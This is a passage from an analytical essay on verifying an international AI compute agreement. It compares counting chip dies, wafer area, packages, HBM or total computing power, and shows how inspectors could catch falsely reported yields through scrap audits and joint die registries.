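| Wafer area | 70,700 mm² | 70,700 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 63 | about 550 |
| Accelerators per wafer if every die works | 63 | 79 |
| Accelerators per wafer after yield losses | 28 | 70 |
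| Logic dies to track for 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 700,000 |

With 12 logic dies per accelerator, as in AMD's MI300X, the last figure would be 1.2 million. A database can easily hold that many entries. Recording which dies went into which package is harder, but necessary because packaging turns several entries into one.

Dividing chips into smaller dies need not increase the number of items inspectors check, because they can check a random sample. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, of which a violator has 10,000 to 100,000. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the violator's chips, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if the violator had 10,000, or 58,000 if it had 100,000. If each chip were seven separately registered dies, the total number of items and the number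 of illicit ones would both be seven times as large, so the sample size would stay the same.

The table also shows a problem with capping wafers. A country could get more accelerators from a fixed allowance by dividing each one into chiplets. The real advantage would be smaller than 70 to 28, because manufacturers can sell many defective large dies with the faulty circuits switched off, and because chiplets need extra area for links. But even with perfect yield, small dies waste less space at the wafer's edge.

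### What each unit would count

An agreement could plausibly count any of five units. The table's site counts come from Shavit's 2023 count of factories able to make chips at 14 nm or below, the 24 packaging companies on BIS's first approved list, and Baker's range for the number of large data centres.

| Unit | Who reports | Where inspectors go | What it misses | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
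| Dies | Foundries | Fewer than two dozen factories | How many dies each accelerator contains | Yield, each customer's orders |
| Wafer area, by node | Foundries | The same factories | What the silicon is for | How busy each factory is |
| Finished packages | Packaging houses | Plants of at least 24 companies | Stockpiled dies, packages linked later | Package design, each customer's orders |
| HBM | Memory makers | Plants of three main companies and CXMT | Accelerators without HBM | Yield, each customer's orders |
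| Total computing power | Designers and owners | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and many small ones | Undeclared data centres | Size and location of computing clusters |

A cap on the number of dies would encourage designers to make dies larger, whereas a die-level threshold encourages them to make dies smaller. An MI300X would count as 12 dies and an H100 as only one, although their computing power is similar. Counting dies is still useful for record-keeping, because each die has one origin and should end up either in one package or as scrap.

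Splitting chips into chiplets mostly wouldn't affect a count of wafer area, because cutting a wafer into more pieces doesn't change its area. Area made on denser nodes should count for more, since a square millimetre of Nvidia's Rubin holds over three times as many transistors as one of the older Ampere generation. Multiplying the area by the node's transistor density, as the US foundry rule does for single packages, would give a rough total of the transistors a factory made.

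A count of all wafers would include those for phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But a wafer at the foundry has no HBM on it yet, and gaming chips also have matrix circuits. Inspectors would have to study the layout or ask the packaging house what happened to the dies.

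Wafer counts for individual factories can also be inaccurate if factories share work. According to SemiAnalysis, an automated overhead track moves wafers between two of SMIC's factories. A wafer could start in one building and finish in the other, so an agreement would have to treat the pair as one site and monitor everything that leaves it.

A finished package is the closest unit to what people mean by an accelerator, and it counts once however many dies it contains. But packages differ enormously in size, and TSMC's planned interposers would let a designer put two and a half times as much silicon into each package by 2028 as today. A cap on packages would therefore have to weight them by their contents.

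Shavit warns that packaging plants are less concentrated than foundries, while Koopmanschap and Barten count only a handful of packaging facilities and point to TSMC's dominance in CoWoS. Both can be right, since many companies can cut and package ordinary chips but few can join large dies and HBM on an interposer. Shavit's warning matters more for an agreement, because a violator could accept the losses of a less capable plant, as Huawei's suppliers have done, or put each die in a simple package and connect the packages over a network.

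An agreement could count high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because dividing the logic die doesn't change how much memory the accelerator needs, and very few companies make HBM. Inspectors should count gigabytes and bandwidth rather than stacks, because newer stacks hold more than older ones. The main weakness is that HBM is no longer a reliable sign of an accelerator, since about half of those Huawei makes in 2026 apparently have none. A cap on HBM would encourage more such designs, and it wouldn't cover stacks that companies stored before it began.

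The draft treaty measures total computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or with more memory than 16 H100s, must be in a monitored data centre. The draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over a network.

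The draft treaty's definition covers a case the US rules miss, in which a buyer mounts ten dies, each with a TPP of 1,580, on separate boards. Under the treaty, those dies add up to one H100-equivalent, and 170 such dies would exceed the limit wherever the owner mounted them.

The two definitions of the unit agree for the H100 but not for newer chips, which gain much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic. If AMD's peak figure for the MI455X is for dense data, one package equals about ten H100s by TPP but only about five at 16-bit precision. Two packages would therefore exceed the 16-unit limit by TPP, but it would take four at 16-bit precision. The treaty would have to specify which definition applies, because Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly so that few individuals would reach it.

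Inspectors also can't verify total computing power by visiting data centres alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking serial numbers on site, but notes that inspectors need a record of which chips should be there. It cites a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. The paper therefore advises inspectors to check the identity of everyone who accompanies them, test whether the machines work, and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

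The record would have to start with an inventory, because production figures don't include existing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller and unknown owners. That inventory covers finished chips, so foundries and packaging houses would have to declare their stocks of unpackaged dies separately. Otherwise, a company could build accelerators from old dies after the agreement began.

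### Finding dies hidden by a false yield

A foundry that reports its wafers honestly can still hide dies by claiming that more dies failed than actually did. Suppose it makes 1,000 wafers of the 115 square millimetre chiplets, and each accelerator needs seven chiplets. The true yield is 80%, but the foundry declares 70% and secretly sells the other 10% of the dies.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
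| Wafers started and completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dies on the wafers | 550,000 | 550,000 |
| Good dies | 385,000 | 440,000 |
| Scrap | 165,000 | 110,000 |
| Good dies shipped to the declared packaging house | 385,000 | 385,000 |
| Good dies diverted | 0 | 55,000 |
| Packages started | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Packages completed, with 2% losses | 53,900 | 53,900 |

A tenth of all the dies have disappeared, enough for about 7,860 more accelerators, even though the packaging house is honest and the declared figures balance at every step, including between it and the foundry. If each accelerator performed like an H100, together they would be equivalent to nearly 500 of the largest clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

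Inspectors could look for suspicious reports by comparing yields across products. In the simple model, a yield of 80% for the accelerator die means about 0.19 defects per square centimetre, and 70% means 0.31. If the same production line also makes a 100 square millimetre phone die, its yield should be about 82% in the first case and 73% in the second. A foundry that reported 82% for the phone die and 70% for the accelerator die would have to explain the difference. The comparison can't prove fraud, because the difference might have an innocent cause, such as early problems with a new design.

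Checking the scrap is a stronger test. The foundry has recorded 165,000 failed dies but has only 110,000 in its scrap, so a third are missing. If the agreement required the foundry to keep its scrap, inspectors could pick failed dies at random from the test records, by wafer number and position, and ask to see them. Six requests would give them a 91% chance of picking at least one missing die. The method also works for smaller frauds, but it takes more requests. If the foundry declared a yield of 79% instead of 80%, it would hide 5,500 dies, and inspectors would need about 48 requests for a 90% chance.

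The foundry could try to fill the gap with other broken silicon, so inspectors need to know that a die is the one in the record. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes an industry standard for die IDs, which usually encode the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The foundry writes the ID during wafer testing by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. But because the foundry writes the IDs, it could put a false one on a substitute. Inspectors could guard against this by watching the tests on randomly chosen wafers, keeping their own copy of the results, and examining the circuits of some scrapped dies under a microscope.

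Failed dies also need supervision after the count, because many of them partly work and another company might be able to use them in accelerators. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without permission. Applying the same rule to bare dies would remove most of the benefit of misreporting yield. Baker adds that a plant could falsely claim to have melted its chips, and suggests that inspectors or cameras watch the destruction. Alternatively, the plant could store the chips until they are obsolete.

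Checking what leaves the factory would help less than it did in nuclear arms control. A 1987 missile treaty let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant, but only those large enough to carry a missile. The 55,000 hidden dies, equivalent to 100 wafers, would weigh about 11 kilograms. Baker also proposes instruments on the production machines and checks on purchases of materials. These would detect undeclared wafers but not a falsely reported yield, because the foundry in this example uses exactly as much material as it declares.

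The packaging house could also overstate its losses. Declaring losses of 5% instead of 2% would hide 1,650 finished accelerators, complete with memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a violator will choose whichever check is weakest, but may also combine small violations that each stay below the limit. It suggests leaving a margin by setting the limit for each check lower than the limit for the whole. For accelerators, that means adding up the unexplained losses at the foundry and the packaging house instead of judging each plant separately.

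Memory makers' records provide another check. The buyer would need about 39,000 stacks of HBM to complete 7,860 extra accelerators with five stacks each. If those records accounted for every new stack, the buyer would have to use old stock, smuggled memory or a design without HBM. The US licence exception for older HBM already requires a small-scale version of this check.

### What the foundry still has to report

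Chiplets seem to move some of the work of control from the foundry to the packaging house. This includes checking the number of dies per package, the HBM, the packages lost in assembly and, if the packaging house also does the final test, the performance of the finished product.

A packaging house's records can't replace the foundry's. The packaging house can measure a die's area, but it relies on others to tell it the node, and it can't know how many good dies the foundry made or whether some went elsewhere. If an agreement counted only packages, a violator could send dies to a plant unknown to inspectors, and the declared plants' records would still be correct. Only the foundry's figures would show that it had made more dies than the declared plants had packaged.

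Each company therefore has only part of the information, a problem that the Semiconductor Industry Association also raised about the foundry rule. This is a strong argument for a joint record. The foundry would enter each wafer's node and test results and each die's area, ID and destination. The packaging house would confirm the dies it received, then give each package an ID and list the dies and memory inside it. The designer would state the intended number of dies per package before production began, so that inspectors could compare it with the finished product.

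A joint record would reveal several kinds of diversion. A die that left the foundry but never arrived would have no receipt. A stockpiled die would have a receipt but no package, and inspectors could ask about any die that had waited longer than, say, six months. A die ID that appeared in two packages would mean someone had copied the ID. The US system, by contrast, relies on a statement about the planned package and doesn't require anyone to match individual dies to it.

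Inspectors would also need a way to read the IDs of dies inside a finished package. According to nacicankaya, they can read an ID through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. For a package with twelve dies, the designer would have to connect those pins to all twelve. An agreement could require this of new designs, but for older accelerators inspectors might have to open a few sample packages.

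A record of production can't show what happens after installation. An owner could legally buy many small packages and link them later, and every entry would still be correct. The registry would therefore have to track packages to their owners, and an agreement would have to combine it with a limit on total computing power, as in the draft treaty.

### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Monthly inspections of 24 chip factories and 100 packaging plants would add up to about 1,500 visits a year, which is a manageable number. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Focusing on data centres, Baker estimates that inspections of AI chips would cost less than the IAEA's or at most ten times as much, relative to the size of the world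 economy.

The number of visits does not measure the full burden on companies. Foundries would have to store and guard scrap that they now discard, and visitors in a production area can disrupt work. Small companies would find the reporting harder than TSMC would. An agreement could exempt small production runs, but a customer could split one large order for a chiplet into ten exempt runs, so any exemption would have to be based on the customer's total over a year.

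Manufacturers could instead build meters into chips to record their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years before enough chips had them. It also warns that hardware controls depend on chipmaking remaining concentrated in a few places, which may not last until the meters are developed. Counting wafers and packages could start earlier because manufacturers already keep most of the records it needs.

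Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Competitors could judge the quality of a foundry's process from its yield and infer a customer's sales plans from its orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes information about who owns chips as less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, because records of use could expose a company's AI models. That argument reduces the concern about the registry of owners but doesn't address the manufacturer's yield data. SMIC, for example, might suspect foreign inspectors of spying.

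Some of the information an agreement would need is already on sale. The OECD uses commercial databases that list the location, capacity, technology and planned expansion of individual chip factories. An agreement would add each factory's actual output and yield.

An agreement could also let inspectors see only part of the record. Under the New START nuclear treaty, Russia and the United States put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that the other side could count them without learning their design. A chip inspector could read the IDs of a random sample of dies without seeing the layout. The foundry could give its full yield figures only to the inspecting body, which would publish national totals.

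nacicankaya proposes a way to make the record verifiable while revealing almost nothing. The foundry would run its list of die IDs through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publish only the code. Nobody can work out the list from the code, but changing even one entry would change the code. If a dispute arose years later, inspectors could ask for the list and use the code to check that it was the original. Web browsers use the same technique to detect forged security certificates.

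The method protects a record from later changes, but it doesn't show whether the record was true when the foundry made it. nacicankaya considers a false original record far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That is reasonable for the dies TSMC has already made, but less convincing for production under a future treaty, when a government could order its own foundry to enter a false yield from the first day. The published code would then preserve the false figure, and inspectors could discover it only by checking the scrap or watching the tests.
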